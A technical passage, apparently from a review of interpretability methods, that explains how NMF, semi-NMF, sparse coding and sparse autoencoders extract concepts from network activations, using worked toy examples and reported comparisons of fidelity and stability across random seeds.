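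Fidelity was lower towards the early layers in both models, with a small dip in the middle of GPT-J. This may be partly because Le Bail and colleagues used the activation of only one token per text, the last one before the answer. In the early layers, much of the relevant information is still at other tokens and has not yet reached that one. An SAE trained on all tokens might show a much smaller decline.

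They also measured coherence without human raters, using a separate language model to check whether the sentences that activated a feature had similar meanings. The scores varied irregularly but were generally better in the upper layers. In GPT-J they also peaked at some intermediate layers, at depths similar to the dip in fidelity. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the model may have organised meanings there without yet aligning them with its output. Because the score depends on the meaning of whole sentences, a feature that responds to question marks would score poorly even though it is easy to recognise. Features of this kind are more likely in early layers, so the score may underrate those layers.

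The layer also restricts the choice of method. Activations between transformer layers contain negative numbers, so ordinary NMF can't factorise them. Beattie and colleagues used semi-NMF instead, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative entries in the concept vectors.

### Comparing layers in practice

No single depth was best in all these networks, so it makes sense to compare a few layers of the network being studied. One could take three or four layers spread over its depth and use the same images, kind of row, factorisation method and number of concepts for each.

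Fidelity, measured on images left out of the factorisation, is the easiest check to run. Setting a minimum in advance, such as 95% of predictions unchanged, and dropping the layers that fall below it is more useful than choosing the layer with the highest fidelity. Factorising the class scores themselves could achieve perfect fidelity with one concept per class, but each concept would only restate the class it was meant to explain.

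Repeating the factorisation on different halves of the images and from different starting values tests whether the concepts are stable. Each run returns the concepts in a different order, so each concept vector has to be paired with the most similar one from the other run before measuring their cosine similarity. These similarities need a baseline, because unrelated vectors without negative entries can still look similar, and how similar they look varies between layers. One option is to shuffle each column of A separately, factorise the shuffled matrix in the same way, and measure how far the similarities between the real concepts exceed those from the shuffled data.

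An intruder test can compare the remaining layers. It should use a random sample of concepts from each layer, since picking the clearest ones will make any layer look good. Participants shouldn't know which layer a set of crops came from. With 36 experts and 15 trials per condition, Fel and colleagues could not tell whether a difference of 4.6 percentage points was real, so a test of several layers needs more people or more trials.

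The three measures can favour different layers, and no formula determines how much fidelity to give up for concepts that people recognise more often. The right depth also depends on the question. Testing whether a classifier identifies elephants by their skin texture requires a layer where texture is still separate from shape, even if a later layer does better on all three measures. A layer closer to the output is probably better for checking whether the classifier relies on the person holding a chainsaw to identify the chainsaw.

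## Extracting a small set of concepts with NMF

Once researchers have chosen the images, the rows and the layer, they have a matrix A of activations to factorise. NMF looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is as close to A as possible:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The expression ‖A − UVᵀ‖² is the sum of squared differences used in dictionary learning generally. Researchers choose the number of concepts, k, beforehand and usually keep it small. With 1,000 crops, 2,048 channels and CRAFT's 25 concepts, A contains about two million numbers, while U and V together contain only 76,200. A good reconstruction is therefore possible only if the same patterns recur in many crops.

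### Solving for one matrix at a time

Finding U is easy when V is known. Each row of U belongs to one crop and can be found separately. It holds the k non-negative coefficients that bring the reconstruction closest to that crop's activation. Finding them is a non-negative least-squares problem. The error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the coefficients, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Finding V when U is known is the same kind of problem, solved one channel at a time.

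A common way to compute NMF alternates between the two:

1. Fill V with non-negative starting values, for instance random ones.
2. Keep V fixed and solve for every row of U.
3. Keep U fixed and solve for V, channel by channel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls any more.

Neither step can raise the error, so it eventually levels off. It may level off well above the lowest possible value, because the error is not convex in U and V together. Suppose A is the single number 1 and k is 1, so we need two numbers u and v whose product is 1. Both u = 2, v = 0.5 and u = 0.5, v = 2 are perfect solutions. In a convex problem, the point halfway between them would also be perfect. Here the halfway point is u = v = 1.25, which gives a product of about 1.56 instead of 1.

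A slightly larger case shows how the procedure can get stuck. Two crops have activations (2, 0) and (0, 1), and only one concept is allowed. The best concept vector is (1, 0), which reconstructs the first crop and leaves a squared error of 1. If the procedure starts from (0, 1) instead, the best coefficients are 0 for the first crop and 1 for the second. Given these coefficients, the best concept vector is again (0, 1), so the procedure stops with an error of 4. Setting both coefficients and both entries of the vector to 1 would reduce the error to 3, but this requires changing U and V at the same time, which the procedure never does.

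Random starting values rarely contain exact zeros, so this problem is easy to avoid. More often, a run ends in a local minimum, where no small change to U and V lowers the error, although a very different factorisation might. It therefore makes sense to run NMF from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

### Four crops and two concepts

Suppose a layer has three channels, and a wheel produces the activation (2, 1, 0) and grass produces (0, 1, 3). Four crops have the activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3), (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3). NMF has to find both the concept vectors and the coefficients from these twelve numbers alone.

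If the starting concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), step 2 gives the four crops the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 3), (2, 3) and (4, 3). These reproduce the outer channels but leave the middle one at zero. In step 3, the middle channel of every crop is half of its first coefficient plus a third of its second, so the new concept vectors are (1, ½, 0) and (0, ⅓, 1). The error is then zero after one round, which doesn't happen with real data.

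These vectors are the wheel and the grass divided by 2 and by 3. Multiplying a concept vector by any positive number and dividing its coefficients by the same number leaves the product unchanged, so NMF cannot determine the scale. For this reason, a larger coefficient for wheel than for grass does not by itself mean that a crop contains more wheel. After rescaling to the original vectors, the coefficients are:

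| Crop | Wheel | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

To describe a new input with these concepts, we keep V fixed and carry out step 2 for that input alone. For the activation (2, 3, 6), the first channel gives a wheel coefficient of 1, and the third gives a grass coefficient of 2. These coefficients also produce the correct middle channel, 1 + 2 = 3.

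The activation (4, 1, 0), which the concepts can't fit exactly, shows the effect of the non-negativity constraint. Ordinary least squares would give 1.82 wheels and −0.08 grasses, and the third channel of the reconstruction would be −0.24, which a ReLU can never produce. Non-negative least squares gives 1.8 wheels and no grass, and the squared error rises only from 0.73 to 0.80.

The method also returns coefficients when an image shows something that is not in the dictionary. If an image of snow produced the activation (0, 4, 0), the closest reconstruction would have coefficients of 0.73 for wheel and 0.33 for grass, although the image shows neither. The squared reconstruction error would be 73% of the activation's squared length, which indicates that the dictionary fits this image poorly. Anyone who uses a dictionary on new images should therefore check each image's error as well as its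 coefficients.

A quicker method is to multiply the activation by each concept vector, channel by channel, and add up the results. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) does this to map where concepts appear in new images. But if two concept vectors share channels, the presence of one concept raises the other's score. In our example, the crop with only a wheel would receive a grass score of 1, because both vectors use the middle channel. The scores may be good enough for a heat map, but they are not the coefficients that rebuild the activation.

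### When mixtures pass for parts

Only one pair of concept vectors reconstructs all four crops with zero error, apart from changes in order and scale. Both vectors must lie in the plane that contains the crops. The crop (2, 1, 0) has a zero in the third channel, and since nothing can be subtracted, any concept used to reconstruct it must also have a zero there. The only such vectors in the plane are multiples of (2, 1, 0). Similarly, the zero in the first channel of (0, 1, 3) means that the grass vector must be a multiple of (0, 1, 3).

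Now suppose that we had only the last two crops, (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3), which both show a wheel on grass. Many dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly, including these three:

| Concept vectors | Coefficients of (2, 2, 3) | Coefficients of (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and grass: (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| The crops themselves: (2, 2, 3), (4, 3, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Wheel and a mixture: (2, 1, 0), (2, 2, 3) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

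All three dictionaries satisfy the constraints and have zero error, so the NMF objective does not favour the parts over the mixtures. The dictionary NMF returns depends on the starting values. Encouraging sparse coefficients would make the problem worse by favouring the dictionary made of the two crops, which has the most zeros in U. Encouraging sparse concept vectors would favour the wheel and the grass, but in a real network nobody knows in advance whether the true parts are sparser than the mixtures.

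This also limits what NMF can do with the chainsaw crops discussed earlier. NMF can find two concepts from crops that mix blade and jeans in different proportions, but these aren't guaranteed to be the blade and the jeans. To guarantee that, some crops have to show the blade without the jeans, and others the reverse. With more than two concepts, NMF doesn't always need a crop of each part on its own, but each part still has to be missing from enough of the crops.

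Non-negativity therefore encourages parts without guaranteeing them. In an additive model, a zero in an activation rules out every concept with a positive value in that channel, and activations after a ReLU can contain many zeros. For this reason, Fel and colleagues expect CRAFT's constraints to produce sparse concept vectors and sparse coefficients. However, CRAFT averages each channel over 49 positions, which removes some zeros from the activations because the average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position. Each row in ICE describes a single position, so it keeps its zeros.

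### How PCA and k-means divide the same crops

With two concepts, PCA without centring also reconstructs our four crops perfectly. Its concept vectors are (0.59, 0.51, 0.63) and (0.68, 0.10, −0.72). The first resembles an average of all the crops, and the second measures how much more wheel than grass a crop contains. Neither vector corresponds to an object, and every crop needs both, even the one that contains only a wheel.

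K-means does worse on these crops. Its best division into two clusters separates weak activations from strong ones. The wheel and the grass form one cluster, with centre (1, 1, 1.5), and the two mixed crops form the other, with centre (3, 2.5, 3). Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which two clusters lie in the same direction from the origin at different distances. K-means would then treat a faint wheel and a strong wheel as separate concepts, whereas NMF would give them the same vector with different coefficients.

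NMF is nevertheless closely related to k-means, and becomes a form of clustering if we also require the columns of U to be perpendicular. The dot product of any two columns must then be zero. Since it is a sum of non-negative terms, every term must be zero, so no crop can use more than one concept.

Fel and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means on EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2 as well as on ResNet50, whose results were discussed earlier. They used about 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. Each table cell gives the values for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower values are better, except for the share of zeros.

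| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 |
| Share of coefficients equal to zero | 0% / 0% / 0% | 68% / 44% / 64% | 95% / 95% / 95% |
| Instability between subsets of images | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Distance between the two distributions | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |
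| Distance to real activations | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The paper defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but its table must show the share that are zero. K-means uses one concept per activation, so its sparsity of 95% is consistent with about 20 concepts, 19 of which have a coefficient of zero for each activation.

NMF is also almost as accurate as PCA and much more stable on the other two networks. The real gap in stability is probably smaller than the scores suggest, though. The scores are based on how similar the directions of concept vectors are, and even unrelated NMF vectors look fairly similar because they have no negative entries.

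The last two rows of the table measure whether the reconstructions are plausible, meaning that they resemble activations the network really produces. This matters because researchers feed reconstructions into the rest of the network, which may behave oddly when given activations it would not otherwise receive. One measure compares the full set of reconstructions with the set of original activations, using the average distance the points would have to move to turn one set into the other. The other measures the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activations.

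K-means reconstructions stay close to real activations because each cluster centre lies among them, but the method replaces all the activations with about 20 points. PCA's negative values can move its reconstructions away from real activations. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes a balance, and it has the most realistic distribution on EfficientNetV2. But PCA has the most realistic distribution on ResNet50 and ties with NMF on MobileNetV2, where the distances to real activations are also almost identical for all methods. NMF's combination of accuracy and stability is a better reason to choose it than plausibility.

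Fel and colleagues also took these measurements at four depths of ResNet50 and found that the results tended to be better at the last layer. This doesn't settle whether concepts merge there. If the activations of a class did merge, there would be fewer patterns to reconstruct, so error and stability could both improve while the concepts became harder to tell apart.

### How many concepts

The reconstruction error can't determine k on its own, because the lowest possible error never rises when k increases. If there are as many concepts as crops or channels, each crop or channel can be its own concept. This reconstructs the activations perfectly but doesn't explain them, and using channels as concepts takes us back to reading off single neurons.

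With k = 1, the four crops from our example get a single vector that mixes wheel and grass. This vector still accounts for 89% of the sum of squares, so the error can be low even when there are too few concepts. One would notice this by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients. If a concept's top crops show wheels, asphalt and bumpers in changing combinations, a larger k may separate them.

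With k = 3, the dictionary might contain the wheel, the grass and the mixture (2, 2, 3). The crop (2, 2, 3) could then be described as one wheel plus one grass, as one mixture, or as half of each, all equally accurately. With real concepts, too large a k tends to produce near-duplicates, such as two kinds of grass that nobody can tell apart, or concepts whose top crops all come from the same photograph. Near-duplicates also split the coefficients between them, so each can look less important than the grass really is.

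Zhang and colleagues used fidelity to compare values of k. They factorised the last feature map of two ResNet50 classifiers, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for 200 species of birds, separately for each class. They tried 5 to 50 concepts per class, in steps of 5. On images not used in the factorisation, they recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the class score changed.

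Fidelity improved as k increased, but NMF fell further behind PCA at larger k. Zhang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the fact that PCA keeps its existing vectors and adds another, whereas NMF readjusts all of its vectors together. The concepts from a run with k = 10 may therefore not reappear in a run with k = 15.

With 30 or more concepts per class, classifying from NMF or PCA reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%. The original networks classified about 76% of the ImageNet photographs and 84% of the bird photographs correctly, so the reconstructions preserved most of their accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues considered only the top five classes as candidates, which is easier than choosing among all 1,000. A small drop in accuracy can also hide a larger number of changed predictions. If the reconstruction turns 6% of the predictions from right to wrong and corrects another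 3%, accuracy falls by only 3 points, although at least 9% of the predictions have changed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum fidelity and choosing k automatically to meet it. This is a reasonable starting point, but a dictionary that preserves the predictions can still be too large for people to understand. Their study with human participants used ten concepts per class, whereas they reported the small loss of accuracy at 30. CRAFT uses 25 concepts. None of these experiments shows that a single dictionary achieves both high fidelity and good interpretability.

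### Activations with negative values

NMF assumes that A has no negative entries, which is true after a ReLU but not at most places in a transformer. The simplest solution is to set the negative values to zero before factorising, as Mikriukov and colleagues did with their image classifiers. However, this makes the activations (3, −2) and (3, 0) identical, so NMF cannot recover the difference between them.

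How much information clipping removes depends on the layer. GELU, a smooth replacement for ReLU that many transformers use, never falls below about −0.17, so clipping its output removes very little. Many recent language models multiply the result by a second number that can be negative, which can produce large negative values that clipping would remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that preprocessing of this kind may distort the structure of the activations. Comparing the model's output for the NMF reconstruction with its output for the original activations includes the error introduced by clipping, which a comparison with the clipped activations would miss.

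Semi-NMF, which Beattie and colleagues used on a vision transformer, leaves the activations as they are and constrains only U:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0

A concept can still only be absent or present in a positive amount, but its vector can lower some channels while raising others. Two concepts can therefore also point in opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy models of superposition.

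Semi-NMF constrains the concepts less than NMF does. With NMF, our four crops determined the wheel and the grass because a zero in a channel could not result from cancellation. Semi-NMF allows cancellation, so the vectors (2, 0, −3) and (0, 1, 3) also reconstruct all four crops perfectly with non-negative coefficients, and the crop that shows only a wheel becomes the sum of the two. Semi-NMF may therefore miss a part even when some crops show it alone, so researchers need another constraint, such as sparse concept vectors.

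### Semi-NMF inside a language model

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Yun and colleagues factorised activations of the language model BERT in a similar way in 2021. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. The MLP is the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. Its neurons compute activations for the token, and a weight matrix turns these into an update to the token's representation. Each concept vector describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and multiplying it by the weight matrix shows what the group adds to the representation.

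Like NMF, their algorithm alternates between updating V and updating U. With U fixed, a formula gives the best V directly, since V has no sign constraint. With V fixed, the algorithm multiplies each coefficient in U by a non-negative factor, which keeps U non-negative. To make the concept vectors sparse, it keeps only the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values in each vector (5% for GPT-2) and sets the rest to zero. In Llama, this leaves each concept with about 140 of 14,336 neurons.

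The researchers also compared three ways of choosing NMF's starting values on Llama. Starting from k-means clusters took 1,484 rounds on average, and starting from random values took 3,325. A method based on singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, fell in between. The number of rounds varied enormously between layers. All three methods produced features of similar quality.

The dataset was small by the standards of language models. The researchers picked 20 concepts from an online catalogue of features and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They factorised the activations of these 200 sentences with k between 100 and 400.

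They tested the features in two ways:

- For detection, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the tokens with the highest coefficients. It then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and the researchers compared how closely the activations in each set matched the concept vector.
- For steering, they strengthened a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for how fluent they were.

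In the detection test, more than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This should happen about half the time if a description is unrelated to its feature. The results were similar to or better than those of large, publicly available SAEs, and better than those of SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same 200 sentences.

In the steering test, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. But the scores were modest, even though the researchers counted only the best setting for each feature. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency rose from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 at layer 23, out of a possible 2.

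These results make semi-NMF a serious option for small, focused collections of text, but they are weaker evidence about SAEs in general. The small SAEs were trained on very little data, and Shafran and colleagues report that the training was unstable and often produced features that were never active. The public SAEs were trained on far more varied text, and the steering test used a random sample of 100 features from each. Nobody has tested this method with thousands of concepts, and Shafran and colleagues say that scaling it up would need further engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes semi-NMF as competitive on small evaluations and notes that large comparisons are still scarce. GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, though its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50 examples (a rank correlation of 0.8).

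Shafran and colleagues found that detection generally improved as k increased, but at layer 12 of Gemma it got worse, perhaps because k exceeded the number of meaningful concepts there. They then factorised the concept vectors with smaller and smaller k. In GPT-2 Small, separate features for the days of the week merged into features such as "weekend", and these merged into a general feature for days.

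The merged features seem to reflect how the models work. In GPT-2 Large, strengthening the neurons shared by all seven day features raised every day name's next-word score by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases. In Llama, a broad feature promoted on average 46% of the words that its narrower features promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated features. "Saturday" and "day of the week" can therefore both be sensible concepts for the same model, and the choice of k depends on the level of detail the researcher wants to study.

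## Learning a large sparse dictionary

A person can look through every concept when each class has 25. Describing everything a network distinguishes takes a much larger dictionary, since ImageNet alone has 1,000 classes and text can be about far more things. Sparse methods learn thousands of concept vectors, or atoms, together and reconstruct each activation from only a few of them.

These dictionaries usually have more atoms than the layer has dimensions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explain in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that language models represent texts as vectors with a few thousand dimensions, but there are many more concepts than that. If a network represents these concepts in superposition, a dictionary with only one atom per dimension can't contain all of their directions.

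### Sparse coding

When a dictionary has more atoms than the activations have dimensions, an activation's coefficients can be ambiguous even if the dictionary is known. Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is three times the first atom plus four times the second, and also five times the third. For any t between 0 and 5, the coefficients 3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t and t reconstruct the activation exactly.

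Sparse coding resolves this by preferring solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Minimising their number directly would mean searching through combinations of atoms, so the classical method penalises the sum of the coefficients instead:

minimise ½‖a − Vu‖² + λ(u₁ + … + u_k) subject to u ≥ 0

Here a is one activation, u holds its coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All atoms have length 1. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that without this rule, one could lower the penalty simply by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller.

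In the example, the coefficients of the perfect solutions add up to 7 − 0.4t. The sum is smallest when t is 5, so the penalty is lowest when only the third atom is used. But the penalty also makes that atom's coefficient, u, too small. With λ = 0.5 and only the third atom in use, the quantity to minimise is ½(5 − u)² + 0.5u, which is lowest at u = 4.5. This leaves (0.3, 0.4) of the activation unexplained. Adding a little of the first atom would lower the error at a rate of 0.3, and adding a little of the second would lower it at a rate of 0.4. Both rates are below the penalty of 0.5, so adding either atom would increase the quantity being minimised.

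This effect is called shrinkage. Refitting corrects it by keeping the selected atoms, dropping the penalty and solving for the coefficients again. In this example, it brings the third atom's coefficient back to 5.

One can also learn the dictionary by alternating, as in NMF, between solving for the coefficients of every activation and updating the atoms. This is slow for large studies, because they use hundreds of millions of activations and solving for each one takes many small steps.

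### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE replaces these steps with a single calculation, the encoder:

u = ReLU(Wa + b)

The reconstruction is Vu plus a constant vector. Training adjusts W, V and the constants together by gradient descent on small batches of activations, so it never has to process the whole matrix A at once. In the original form, the training objective includes the same penalty on the sum of the coefficients as sparse coding. Later variants control sparsity in other ways:

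- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest coefficients of each activation and sets the others to zero. It doesn't need the penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, which lets a complicated activation use more atoms than a simple one.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets coefficients below it to zero.

The encoder is fast, but it computes each coefficient independently. Suppose it multiplies the activation (3, 4) by each atom, like the quick method for heat maps in the previous section, with no constant b. The coefficients are 3, 4 and 5. All three atoms are active, and together they give (6, 8), twice the activation. A constant of −4 would set the first two coefficients to 0 but also reduce the third to 1. TopK with K = 1 gives the right answer here because it keeps only the 5.

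Training can find better encoder weights than the atoms themselves, but no ReLU encoder can solve this example for activations of every strength. The third atom is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so if its feature stays off for any amount of the first atom alone and any amount of the second alone, it must also stay off for the third. TopK can select the right atoms but give them the wrong coefficients. For the activation (4, 3) and K = 2, multiplying by the atoms correctly selects the first and third, but gives them coefficients of 4 and 4.8 instead of 1.75 and 3.75.

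*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) measured this gap on synthetic activations with known atoms and coefficients. The activations had 768 dimensions, and each combined about 60 atoms from a dictionary of 3,072 to 12,288. After training SAEs on these activations, the researchers kept the learned atoms fixed and solved for the coefficients of each activation separately. The table gives the results when all atoms were equally common. Dictionary recovery is the average cosine similarity between the true atoms and their learned counterparts, and coefficient recovery is the correlation between the true and estimated coefficients.

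| SAE | True atoms | Dictionary recovery | Coefficient recovery in one pass | Coefficient recovery per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 3,072 atoms, the SAEs had learned nearly the right dictionary, and much of the remaining error came from the encoder. With 12,288 atoms, better coefficients hardly helped because the atoms were wrong. The TopK score of 0.18 is close to chance, since matching two sets of 12,288 random vectors in 768 dimensions would give a score somewhat above 0.1.

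### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same texts in the same order and differed only in the seed. The researchers then paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its atom and its encoder weights both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

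The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 atoms shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features with a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap between runs depended heavily on the settings. Bigger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, found more than 90% of features in both runs.

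A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Shared features scored higher on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single run can therefore miss many features that people would understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

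The unshared features may also matter less to the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), a larger study across models, layers and SAE variants, found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they tended to lie in subspaces of a few dimensions that recurred between runs. Two SAEs can find the same subspace and divide it along different directions, so comparing atoms one by one underestimates how much the SAEs have in common.

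Peng and colleagues report more stability than one might expect from these results. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a counterpart, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their atoms. For PCA, the share of directions common to different collections was mostly zero and never above 15%.

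Peng and colleagues explain this by assuming that activations really are sparse sums of fixed atoms. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", so they could have used the same number of words by having "tree" and "sidewalk" instead. A dictionary that is too small for all the atoms should therefore contain the most common ones instead of mixtures. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this. If a dictionary with m atoms has close to the lowest possible error, it contains every true atom that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common.

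The 70% and 30% figures are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Peng and colleagues checked whether the features in a small dictionary, which are mostly common, also appear in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries, which also contain many rare features. In their experiments, too, the features shared by all nine runs included the most frequent ones, and the rarest tended to appear in only one run. However, the proof requires a suitable level of sparsity and a nearly optimal dictionary, and training may not find such a dictionary.

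### Tying atoms to the data

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space, even far from any activation the network produces. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) instead makes each atom a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so the method first uses k-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each average, because the centres don't include the most extreme activations.

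This version was compared with other methods on the vision transformer DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs. Convex-NMF, a relative of semi-NMF, builds its atoms from the activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
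| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

The archetypal SAE was about as accurate as the best SAEs and as stable as the relatives of NMF. Some of this stability may come from the initialisation. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at the cluster centre with the same index, so if the runs used the same centres, they started from the same dictionary regardless of the seed.

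The atoms of the three most stable methods are also more alike. Their dictionaries had a stable rank, roughly the number of directions that dominate a dictionary, of between 5 and 7, compared with 142 for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues regard this as a sign of useful structure. But similar atoms inflate the stability scores, as in the earlier comparison of NMF and PCA, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.54 probably exaggerates the gain.

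A test with known answers gives better evidence for the method. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, passed them through four vision models, and gave every dictionary as many atoms as there were kinds of object. They measured how accurately the best feature for each object indicated whether that object was in the collage. Accuracy was 95 to 96% for the archetypal SAE, 81 to 83% for TopK SAEs, and 83 to 84% for semi-NMF. The last two results are weaker than they look, because with 9 to 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time if the four objects in each collage were different.

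### Solving for every input during training

Choi and colleagues suspect that poor coefficients are one reason why SAEs learn different dictionaries, because training uses these coefficients to update the atoms. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch of activations, it takes three steps:

1. Solve the sparse coding problem separately for each activation.
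2. Refit the non-zero coefficients without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage.
3. Update the atoms to improve the reconstruction, with an extra penalty if atoms used for the same activation point in very similar directions.

The synthetic tests covered 16 settings, combining four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, with four distributions of atom frequency, from equal to very uneven. ConSDL recovered the atoms and coefficients almost perfectly in all of them. The SAEs did well with small dictionaries and fairly equal frequencies, but got much worse as the dictionary grew and more atoms became rare. However, these tests suit ConSDL because the activations were constructed as sparse sums of atoms.

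For real networks nobody knows the true atoms, so the researchers measured agreement between runs with three different random seeds. They used two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. ConSDL's average agreement was 0.84 for the atoms, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE variants but only 1.9% higher than the best variant. The improvement was larger for the coefficients, where ConSDL's average agreement of 0.78 was 35.9% higher than the SAE average and 13.3% higher than the best variant on that measure.

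Solving for every input also increases the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small networks and don't know whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

### Why agreement does not make a feature real

In the synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the truth, at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for coefficients. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning of poor recovery, but high agreement is harder to interpret because methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the network's concepts.

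PCA, the simplest example, returns the same directions every time it is applied to the same data, but neither direction corresponded to an object in the earlier example with wheels and grass. Duplicate atoms can also raise the agreement score. When Choi and colleagues left out ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms, agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 45% of the atoms were no longer usable, mostly because they were near-copies of others.

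All runs also share an objective, which can distort features in the same way in every run. Dorrell shows that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. For instance, if the network has a "poodle" feature that is active only when its "dog" feature is, an optimal dictionary can't contain both unchanged.

More data doesn't necessarily reveal which explanation is correct. Squires and Ravikumar give an example with only two possible activations, which occur equally often. In one explanation, two concepts are equally common and each always produces its own activation. In the other, one concept occurs three quarters of the time, producing the first activation in two thirds of those cases and the second in the rest. The other concept occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces the second activation. Both explanations predict the same data, so even if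 every run settled on the first, that would not rule out the second.

Similar atoms from two runs may also affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes reporting how many matched pairs have atoms with the same effect on the output, as well as how many have similar atoms. In DINOv2, the share of pairs whose atoms had the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

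### Random baselines and untrained networks

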